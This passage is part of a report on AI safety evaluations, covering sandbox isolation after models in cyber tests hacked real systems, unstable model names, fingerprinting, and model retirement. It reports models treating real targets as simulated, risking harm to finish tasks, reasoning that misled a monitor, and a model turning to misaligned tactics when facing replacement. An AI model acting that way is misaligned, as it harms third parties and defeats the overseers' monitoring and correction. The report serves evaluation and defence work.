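Partners should run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection, by default, is to the model's own API, and they must verify the setup before every evaluation. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But isolation makes the tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some scenarios lose much of their value without internet access. Anthropic therefore allows exceptions, and will work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test's limits. The UK institute's experience suggests that this will be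 difficult.

Before the run, the partner should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The partner should also confirm that the challenge can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks for another way to finish. These checks would not catch a target that fails halfway through, as happened to the research model. Giving the model a working way to quit would probably help in that case. When Anthropic replayed that transcript with permission to abandon a broken task, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The January model had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's own test software prevented it.

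Every prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants partners to write these as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet can be false. Its experiments suggest that a model may not follow such an instruction for long. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder about scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run contained almost 1,900 actions, so one paragraph at the beginning may have little effect by the end.

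A live monitor that has been given the test's scope should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against it, alert a person to any violation and end the run. Irregular points out that logs from a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, so ordinary security tools flag almost everything. But in a closed test, any successful connection to an outside address is a fault, which a simple rule can check for.

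Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic tested one on the Mythos 5 transcript, in which the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor treated this as true and flagged only about 1% of actions. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's new blocking monitors, built to detect attempts to leave a test environment, reliably caught these incidents.

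Anthropic has not explained how it will check that partners follow the four practices. This matters because Anthropic had already wrongly assumed that a contractor's network was closed. OpenAI promised in August to review its arrangements for third-party tests, including how it approves internet access and when a test must stop.

### A weak supplier market, careless operations or misaligned models

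The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argues that the real danger is concentration, because the major labs depend on one small company, Irregular, for their evidence on cyberattacks. Labs have few alternatives. The startup executive Sandeep Bhimireddy sees Irregular as one of a few organisations with the necessary skills, alongside METR and Apollo Research, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular after the incidents.

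The Next Web weakens its case by including the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI says was separate. The UK institute's tests also went wrong, and Irregular wasn't involved. But METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party, so such incidents are not inevitable when outsiders run tests. Concentration explains how one company's mistake could affect four labs, but not why nobody checked the connection. Concentration may also have helped once Anthropic found the problem, since Irregular could warn OpenAI two days after hearing about it.

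The evidence is stronger for an operational failure that the labs and the contractor shared. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping test models offline was a matter of "basic control measures". Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that cybersecurity standards from years ago could have prevented the failures. Anthropic accepted a share of the blame, writing that both companies could have tested the network before starting, watched the logs live and reviewed more transcripts, and that third-party evaluations were the main thing its security work that spring had overlooked. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta in a letter which internal standards governed the isolation of its tests, whether it had followed them, and whether its staff had monitored the tests in real time.

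In July, Anthropic also thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. The models had written that everything they met was part of the exercise, and Anthropic largely believed them. By September it had changed its mind. It now faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

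The change rests partly on a comparison between how Mythos 5 treated outputs during its run and how fresh copies of the model judged the same outputs. Anthropic showed the copies these outputs one at a time and without context, and they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Adding stronger evidence to the transcript that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not significantly change its actions. It gave up its original plan only when the output included an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet.

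Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, and it usually backed off when researchers added a notice forbidding access. The research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company's name, and Anthropic presented this in July as an encouraging sign. But in replays from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high to apply elsewhere, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right, this time, that they were in a simulation. Still, the gap between models in the same scenario is hard to explain by network settings alone.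 Irregular's view that the break-ins revealed little about any model may be right for the badly protected website it discussed, but it doesn't fit the Mythos 5 case.

The harm could not have happened without the open internet connection, and closing it is the quickest fix. Anthropic's evidence about its models matters for tests that need internet access and for ordinary use, where models are often online. Verma (2026) similarly argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that locking down test environments is not enough while people remain poor at detecting when an agent is out of control.

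Anthropic says it trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. Employees found the version without them more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between runs, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Its alignment tests before release had never included a cyber challenge that mixed real and simulated elements and had no solution within the permitted scope.

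## Model names that stay the same while the system behind them changes

Safety evaluations report results under a model's name, but the company that hosts the model can change the system behind that name. A safety claim about "GPT-4o" may then describe a system that no longer exists. This can make a result unusable within a month, even if the evaluator used a reliable grader in a properly closed environment.

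### What answers a request

A hosted model includes more than its weights. The provider usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Filters may check the request and the answer. The provider also chooses the settings, software and chips used to run the weights, and it can change any of these layers separately.

| Layer | What it does | How it can change under one name |
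|---|---|---|
| Weights | Work out how likely each next token is | The lab trains the model further |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | The provider adds or removes a line |
| Filters | Block dangerous requests or answers | The provider retrains a classifier or moves its threshold |
| Inference settings | Control how random the wording is and how long the model reasons | The provider lowers the default reasoning effort |
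| Serving software | Runs the weights for many users at once | An update rounds numbers differently |
| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | A request goes to a different type of chip |

Anthropic tells developers that it keeps the weights behind each model ID fixed but may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

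In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o twice and then restored the previous version within about five days, keeping the same name throughout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing newly trained weights in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Two people who asked GPT-4o the same question that Monday could therefore have reached different systems.

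OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. This happened in ChatGPT, where OpenAI regularly updates the model, so it is weaker evidence about dated API snapshots, which OpenAI promises to keep fixed.

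A product can also get worse while the API stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in spring 2026. In March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort and later introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. In April, it added a system prompt line limiting the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that line, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Tests of the same models through the API would have missed all three changes.

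Serving software can change how a model behaves even when its weights stay the same. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same open-weight models on five serving programs and a reference program, with identical prompts, settings and hardware. A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored between 61.9% and 78.5% on school maths problems depending on the program, and its vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points. Much of the maths gap came from Ollama, which penalised repeated words by default and added an extra token to the prompt. Users can correct such defaults, but smaller differences remained because the programs round numbers differently, and one changed token early in an answer can alter everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar effects from changing only the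 number or version of the chips, or how many requests they process together.

### When a safety claim still has a subject

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give this problem a formal vocabulary. Let I be the set of identifiers, such as model names, and S the set of possible system configurations, including every layer that could affect the tested behaviour. A resolution is a mapping

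r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

Each model name maps to the configuration that serves requests for it, or to ⊥ if there is none, for example because the provider has retired the model.

With a hosted model, the result also depends on the circumstances of the request, c, such as its date, region or user account. A name i has referential stability over a set of circumstances C if

r(i; c) = s for every c in C

where s is a single configuration. In words, everyone who uses the name in those circumstances reaches the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis write this as stable(r, i, C). A name can be stable for one afternoon and unstable over a year, so calling it stable means little without saying when and for whom.

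A safety claim about i, meant for use in C, is bound if

stable(r, i, C) and r(i) ≠ ⊥

Otherwise, the claim is unbound. The second condition excludes retired names, which count as stable because they no longer lead to any system. An unbound claim may still be true of the system that someone tested, but later readers have no reliable way to find that system.

Software developers solved much of this problem with hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If the file changes, so does its hash. Git, a system for tracking versions of code, identifies each commit, or saved version, by a hash of its contents. Developers can also label a commit with a tag such as "version 2", but they can later move that tag to a different commit. A dated model snapshot is more like a tag, because users have to trust the provider not to change the model behind the name.

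Under this definition, a name is unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, but Ristea and Mavroudis do not give a test for what counts as material. If any change counts, hardly any hosted model is stable. If only changes that affect a safety score count, an evaluator may have to repeat the safety test to find out whether the name is stable, though a stable name should make repeating the test unnecessary.

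### An auditor who tests before release

Suppose a lab gives an auditor a private API for an unreleased model, and the auditor finds that it refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests. A month later the lab releases the model and cites the result. The result applies to the released model only if the public name leads to the same configuration as the private API, and only for as long as it continues to do so. The lab could change the configuration by training the model a little more before release or by writing a new system prompt afterwards, and the auditor would still see the expected name.

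An auditor who can't check whether a model name still refers to the same system could repeat the audit on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, the auditor has to assume that any later conversation might involve an untested system, which makes the original audit nearly useless.

Auditors sometimes deliberately test a system that differs from the public one, as Irregular did in its cyber tests without filters. Such results can still apply after release if the claim covers only the weights, such as "without filters, these weights can solve this challenge". Changing a filter would not affect that claim, but further training would. A claim about how often the public product refuses harmful requests also depends on the filters and system prompt. Auditors could probably avoid some confusion by listing which parts of the system each claim covers.

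After an incident, regulators may also be unable to tell which version of a model was responsible. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok model could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed as a fix.

### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

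OpenAI's older API returns a code called system_fingerprint with each answer. The company says the code identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and has told developers to treat a new code as a sign of change. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 responses, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 from a single account, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, so that only the date varied.

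| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dated 13 May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, dated 20 November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, dated 6 August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, undated | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, dated 14 April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, undated | 7.2% | 223 |

Dated model names also had dozens of fingerprints. An auditor who recorded one fingerprint during a test would usually get a different one on the next request, even if nothing important had changed.

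These counts do not show that the models behaved differently. OpenAI has never published exactly what the code covers, and a new code could mean new weights or just another group of servers running the same weights. With 223 codes in two months, a large pool of servers and frequent software updates seem a much more likely explanation than 223 retrained models. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names was stable, but counting codes cannot show that the configurations differed materially, as their own definition requires.

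Other research suggests that the codes are a poor guide to behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 19 OpenAI endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) every hour in 2025 and flagged no changes. Their results are not conclusive, because they made their observations before the fingerprint study and their detection method ignored small shifts.

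In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) compared models' fingerprint codes with their answers. They repeatedly asked models from four providers to rank the same ten solutions. GPT-4.1's rankings were identical in 85.4% of pairs with the same fingerprint and 88.4% of pairs with different fingerprints. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but its rankings matched only 87.9% of the time.

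Zhu and Zhang used a strict test, in which swapping any two solutions in the list counted as a mismatch. With the Qwen model they studied most closely, full rankings matched about 80% of the time, but the top choice matched about 95%. Waiting a day made almost no difference, which suggests random variation rather than a lasting change. A refusal rate averaged over hundreds of prompts should vary much less.

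OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) recommends that providers let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available and give trustworthy assurances that those versions have not changed. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues know of no closed-model provider that does all three.

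### Hardware attestation

Attestation would let an auditor check a model's identity without seeing its weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed so that even the machine's operator cannot secretly alter what runs there. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The provider loads the weights and serving configuration into the protected area.
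2. The hardware produces a report that ties this exact setup to a signing key.
3. The system signs each answer with the key.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the report with the one saved during the audit.

Any change to the covered setup produces a different report. The provider can't hide the change by making the new model answer test questions like the old one, because the auditor compares the setup, not the answers.

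The method assumes that the provider sets up the hardware honestly and cannot tamper with it afterwards. A provider that controlled the whole attestation system could still cheat. The provider also has to cooperate. Running large commercial models this way would take considerable engineering and a key management system, which Ristea and Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI.

Attestation also covers only what the provider puts inside the protected area. If a safety filter runs on another machine, the provider could weaken it without changing the attestation report. If a provider legitimately uses dozens of configurations, the auditor would need to approve a report for each one.

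A more ambitious approach is to use zero-knowledge proofs, with which a provider would prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, again without revealing the weights. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for normal use.

### Behavioural fingerprinting

Outsiders can look for changes without the provider's help by recording how a model behaves and checking later whether it still behaves that way. Chauvin and colleagues built a very cheap version. Their program sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its likeliest next tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the program collects several samples from each period and calculates

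S = (1/n) × Σ |aₖ − bₖ|

Here aₖ and bₖ are the average log probabilities of token k in the earlier and later samples, and n is the number of different tokens. The program then repeatedly shuffles all the samples into two random groups and recalculates S. If the original S is larger than almost all the recalculated values, the system has probably changed.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 to $332 for two older methods. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not discuss details, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

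The method needs log probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the output tokens and reports testing it on 131 endpoints.

A harmless prompt may not reveal that a safety filter has been weakened. Further training usually affects a model's answer to "x", but weakening a classifier that only blocks requests about weapons would not. Safety auditors therefore also need prompts that should trigger the safeguards. Even then, an alarm shows only that something changed, because Chauvin and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a software update from new weights.

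Behavioural fingerprinting also assumes that the provider is not trying to defeat it. A provider that recognised the test prompts could answer them with the old model, or train the new one to give the same answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes another tactic, randomly mixing answers from the advertised model and a substitute. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the check, and keeping others private and changing them over time. If the private prompts show a change that the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the test. The auditor would also have to make the private requests look like ordinary traffic. These precautions make cheating harder but do not prove that the system is the same, so Ristea and Mavroudis prefer attestation when the provider has a reason to hide a change.

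### Whether different hosts serve the same model

The same model name can refer to different systems at different hosts, even if no host changes its system. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Hosts may compress the weights to save money, train them further or add a watermark. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports on a test in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got noticeably different scores on a maths competition depending on the host.

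Such differences do not necessarily mean that a host is dishonest or that its service is worse. *DiFR* (2025) found large differences between hosts of a small Llama model but treated them as evidence of different setups, not lower quality.

Sending every request to one host doesn't remove the variation in a model's outputs. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used eight models on 33 hosts through OpenRouter to classify sentences from British political manifestos, 100 times each. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within individual hosts.

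On the researchers' own hardware, the results were perfectly repeatable. Zhu and Zhang got less repeatable results from their harder ranking task on a server they controlled. Rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet, but only 89.3% when it was also handling other requests. Keeping a copy of open weights holds the most important part of the system constant, but the evaluator still has to control the other parts.

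Some companies may be selling a different model from the one they name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied resellers that offer unofficial access to well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from the official version's. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by where their knowledge runs out. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

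A host that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to detect. A host's settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusts for the overall shift and counts the unlikely answers that remain. It wrongly flagged honest hosts in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 test settings, but in one setting it never detected an older version of the same model. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method on closed models.

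Even a small substitution could matter for safety. If a host sent 10% of requests to a model that refused only 45% of harmful ones, the overall refusal rate would fall from 95% to 90%. An attacker who kept repeating a request would reach the weaker model about once every ten tries.

### How many prompts it takes to see a weaker safeguard

An auditor can also measure the refusal rate again and compare it with the original. Suppose the true rate has fallen from p₁ = 0.95 to p₂ = 0.90. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (its significance level). For a two-sided test with separate samples of prompts, the number needed on each date is

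n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 0.925. The multipliers 1.960 and 0.842 come from the chosen significance level and power. The top of the fraction is about 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025, which gives about 435 prompts on each date. On average, the auditor would see about 413 refusals the first time and 392 the second.

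Smaller changes take far more prompts to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% would take about 8,200 prompts on each date. Using the same prompts on both dates and comparing the two answers to each one can reduce this number, because some prompts are harder to refuse than others. The auditor must also use the same version of the grader both times.

More frequent testing creates more false alarms. An auditor who ran the test every week at the 5% level would get two or three a year on average, even if the system never changed. Using a 1% level would reduce this to about one every two years but raise the number of prompts needed on each date to about 650. A cheap hourly check could trigger extra refusal tests between the scheduled ones, but the auditor would still need the scheduled tests to catch any filter change the hourly check missed.

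## Retired models and the repeatability of published safety results

Even if a provider never changes the system behind a model name, it will usually retire the model in the end. Requests then fail, and anyone who wants to repeat a published test has to ask the lab for help or find another company that still runs the model.

### How providers retire models

When a provider deprecates a model, it announces a retirement date and recommends a replacement, but the model stays available until then. On that date, which OpenAI calls the shutdown date, the provider switches the model off and requests return an error. The minimum notice depends on the provider and the type of model. The periods below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the *Model Support Policy* of DigitalOcean, which hosts models from several developers.

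| Provider | Type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants, such as chat and coding versions | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Preview models | As little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released models | 60 days |
| DigitalOcean | Models on its platform | 14 days |

OpenAI sometimes gives more notice than it promises. In April 2026 it gave three months' notice before ending a preview model for operating computers. Anthropic gives close to its minimum notice. It deprecated Claude Opus 4 on 14 April 2026 and retired it 62 days later. An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* policy set the standard minimum at six months. Anthropic still publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is 9 November 2027. But a model can be retired quickly. Anthropic retired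 Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name, 5 August 2025.

Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to platforms it operates. Amazon sets its own dates for Claude on Bedrock, as does Google for the version it manages, so a model may disappear from Anthropic's API while a host still offers it, or the other way round. Anthropic tells cloud customers to check which dates apply to them and not to rely on an email. DigitalOcean may adjust its notice to match the end dates Anthropic and OpenAI set.

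A test can also become impossible to repeat while its model is still available. In the API version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed temperature and two other settings that control how random the wording is. Evaluators can still set them on older models through an older API version. On Claude 4.7 and later models, even older API versions accept only the default values.

### How much research depends on deprecated models

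In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), Dong, Locatelli and colleagues audited all 74,029 papers from 2018 onwards in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, as it stood on 24 June 2026. They had an open-weight model list the models used in each paper, then checked 425 of these listings by hand and found that about 95% were correct. They then looked up the official deprecation and shutdown dates of the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

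| Papers | Number | Share of closed-model papers |
|---|---|---|
| Used a closed model from one of the three companies | 20,575 | 100% |
| Used at least one version since deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| Used at least one version already shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Used only closed models already shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The share affected by shutdowns has almost certainly risen since June. GPT-4 alone appears in 6,513 of the papers, and OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for October.

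Only 14% of the mentions of closed models named an exact snapshot. Where authors wrote just "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the dates for the whole model line. They could not match vaguer names such as "ChatGPT" to any version, which is one reason they call their figures lower bounds.

The audit covers language-processing papers in general and has no separate count for safety evaluations. It also counts a paper as affected even if the retired model supplied only one row of a comparison table, so the paper's main conclusion may not depend on that model. Safety evaluations are probably at least as exposed to model retirements, because many of them are about one particular commercial model.

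Medical research has the same problem. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of models from the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of them, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Slow publication makes this worse. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a third appeared after Anthropic had retired it, and 43 of the 101 papers on Gemini 1.5 Pro appeared after Google had retired that model.

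### What happened when researchers tried to repeat studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The team reproduced two of the five in part and none in full. Dong and colleagues overstate this result when they cite the paper as finding that none of 85 studies based on OpenAI models could be fully reproduced.

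Most of the other studies failed for ordinary reasons. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had gaps that nobody could repair. Deprecated models prevented replication of at least four of the 18 promising studies, fewer than missing files did. But a retired closed model is harder to fix than broken code, which a patient researcher can often repair, because only the provider can bring the model back.

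A missing version number can make even a completed rerun hard to interpret. One study reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the test 15 times and got between about 46% and 55%. The original paper did not say which GPT-4 snapshot it used, and Angermeir's team had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. The gap could come from differences in the model or the software, or from a mistake in the first study.

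*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) describes another study that can no longer be fully repeated. The study tested whether models describe a prompt's structure the same way each time, using open models run by one commercial host. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and by 17 August the host had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main table. Copies of the open weights may survive elsewhere, but the study measured the models as this host ran them.

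Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which were enough to recheck much of the analysis. For example, about one in five of the items that models marked as copied from the prompt's labels matched none of those labels. Sarkar writes that half the paper would have been impossible to check from summary figures alone.

### Which safety questions need the original model

A natural way to check a disputed safety result is to rerun the test with the disputed part changed. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced. The model preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other option, it turned to what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned behaviours. A critic might suspect that the contrived scenario caused this. But Opus 4 has not been available through Anthropic's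 standard API since June 2026, so the critic can no longer use that API to test the model in a more natural scenario.

Retirement also makes it harder to tell whether models are getting safer. Let S(m, t) be the score of model m on version t of a test. If a lab compares new model B with the published score of old model A, but has updated the test in the meantime, the difference has two parts:

S(B, t₂) − S(A, t₁) = [S(B, t₂) − S(A, t₂)] + [S(A, t₂) − S(A, t₁)]

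When two models are scored on different tests, the gap between their scores combines the difference between the models with the effect of changing the test. Suppose model A, now retired, refused 95% of an old set of harmful prompts, and model B refuses 93% of a harder new set. B looks two points worse, but if A would have refused only 90% of the new prompts, B is three points better. Once A is unavailable, evaluators who saved its answers can regrade them with a new grader, but they cannot find out how A would have answered the new prompts.

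Incident investigators need the original model for a similar reason. Anthropic learned much of what it knows about the break-ins in Irregular's environments by replaying transcripts on the models involved. The earliest of those incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, a large part of the life of a model retired after a year. Sarkar had a smaller version of this problem. An earlier draft reported that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible through the host. Sarkar later suspected that a 60-second time limit in the study's own software was responsible, but the host had already withdrawn the model, so Sarkar dropped the claim and left the cause unresolved.

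Other safety findings can outlast the model that produced them. Angermeir and colleagues quote the Association for Computing Machinery's distinction between reproducing a result with the original authors' materials and replicating it with independently made ones. Dong and colleagues counted only experiments that nobody can run again, and did not ask whether the conclusions were still testable. Anyone can use a current model to test the claim that some models behave badly when threatened with replacement, but testing another model cannot confirm that Opus 4 was safe enough to release.

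After a lab withdraws a model everywhere, whether that model was safe to sell matters less. But outsiders still have good reason to ask whether the old tests were sound, because the lab may use the same tests to judge its next model.

A failed replication on a newer model can be hard to interpret. Angermeir and colleagues repeated a study of a prompting method that had improved code summaries in three programming languages. On the GPT-3.5 snapshot they could still access, the method helped slightly with Java and made results worse for Python and PHP. The original finding may have been true of an earlier snapshot, or it may never have been reliable.

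### Why preserved weights do not give researchers access

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models deployed for "significant internal use" from the announcement onward. When Anthropic deprecates a model, it interviews the model about its development and use, includes the interview in a report on the model, and stores the report with the weights. It does not promise to act on any preferences the model expresses.

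Storing the weights of retired models prevents an irreversible loss, because Anthropic could rerun an old test itself or let someone else do so. But outsiders cannot send prompts to stored weights. Anthropic acknowledges on its deprecation page that researchers lose access to retired models, and says only that it hopes to make them publicly available again at some point.

The promise also leaves out system prompts, safety classifiers and serving software, which a safety test may depend on. It covers early versions of a model only if their internal use was significant enough, so it may not cover the model in the January break-in, which was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

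Claude Opus 3 is the exception. Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic says it intends to grant requests for API access liberally. It chose Opus 3 partly because researchers and users found the model unusually interesting, and it has not committed to doing the same for other models.

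OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and directs them to its sales team. A large company could perhaps keep a judge model running that way, but a university group checking one safety claim probably could not afford it.

### Whether labs should keep old models running

The main argument for retirement is cost. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves, and that retiring old models frees capacity for new ones. A lab with 20 models would have to keep machines ready for all of them, even if hardly anyone used most of them.

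Old models also have old safeguards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic describe newer models as safer when they explain why they retire older ones. If a lab kept every model public, an attacker could pick the easiest one to jailbreak. This argument for retirement is strongest for a model that is still capable enough to do serious harm. Much older models would give an attacker little that newer open-weight models don't already offer.

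Both arguments are much weaker against limited access for researchers than against keeping old models open to everyone. A researcher who can wait for results doesn't need machines kept ready, so a lab could load an old model for a few days each quarter and run approved tests in a batch. It could also check who was requesting access. The arrangement for Opus 3 suggests that access by request is workable for at least one model, though Anthropic has not said what it costs.

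Anthropic lists safety risks among the downsides of retirement because some models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that retiring models also damages the alignment of later ones. The essay, which Starlight wrote for the research group Anima Labs and calls unfinished, reports that newer Claude models object to deprecation less than older ones do. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the lab. They may equally have learned from training to accept retirement calmly, which is one of Anthropic's stated aims. To test these explanations with new questions, researchers would need the older models as well.

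Evaluators can keep some of their work repeatable without the lab's help. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for research that has to stay repeatable, and archiving the weights alongside the paper. An open-weight model cannot replace a closed one when the claim is about the closed one, but it is a useful control. If an evaluator runs the same test on a saved open model every year and the score changes, the test has probably changed. The evaluator has to keep a copy of the weights because, as Sarkar found, a host can withdraw open models too.

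Saved transcripts are even cheaper, and others can check them for grading mistakes and faulty analysis. But labs may be unable to publish transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, because they could contain working attacks or instructions for making weapons.

### Checklists and standards for safety claims

Dong and colleagues propose that authors report the exact snapshot of each closed model, along with four other items:

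- the platform and type of access they used, including any memory, search or other tools
- whether the provider still serves the model and when it plans to retire it
- how others can check the work after retirement
- how many requests the study made and roughly what they cost

The third item matters most here. Authors can meet it by releasing raw outputs, by naming an open-weight substitute and reporting its score, or by stating that exact replication will be impossible. Stating this is more honest than omitting it, but a paper that does only this could complete the whole checklist and still leave readers with nothing to rerun.

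Similar schemes have had discouraging results. Some conferences award badges to papers after reviewers examine their code and data. Angermeir and colleagues found that, a year later, half the papers with a badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers and found that a badge often meant the materials existed but didn't guarantee that they would run. Angermeir and colleagues also saw no sign that studies naming an exact model version were easier to reproduce, though they had only five runnable studies, far too few to settle the question. The checklist would still be worth adopting, because it takes little work and a reader who knows which snapshot was used can at least check whether it still exists.

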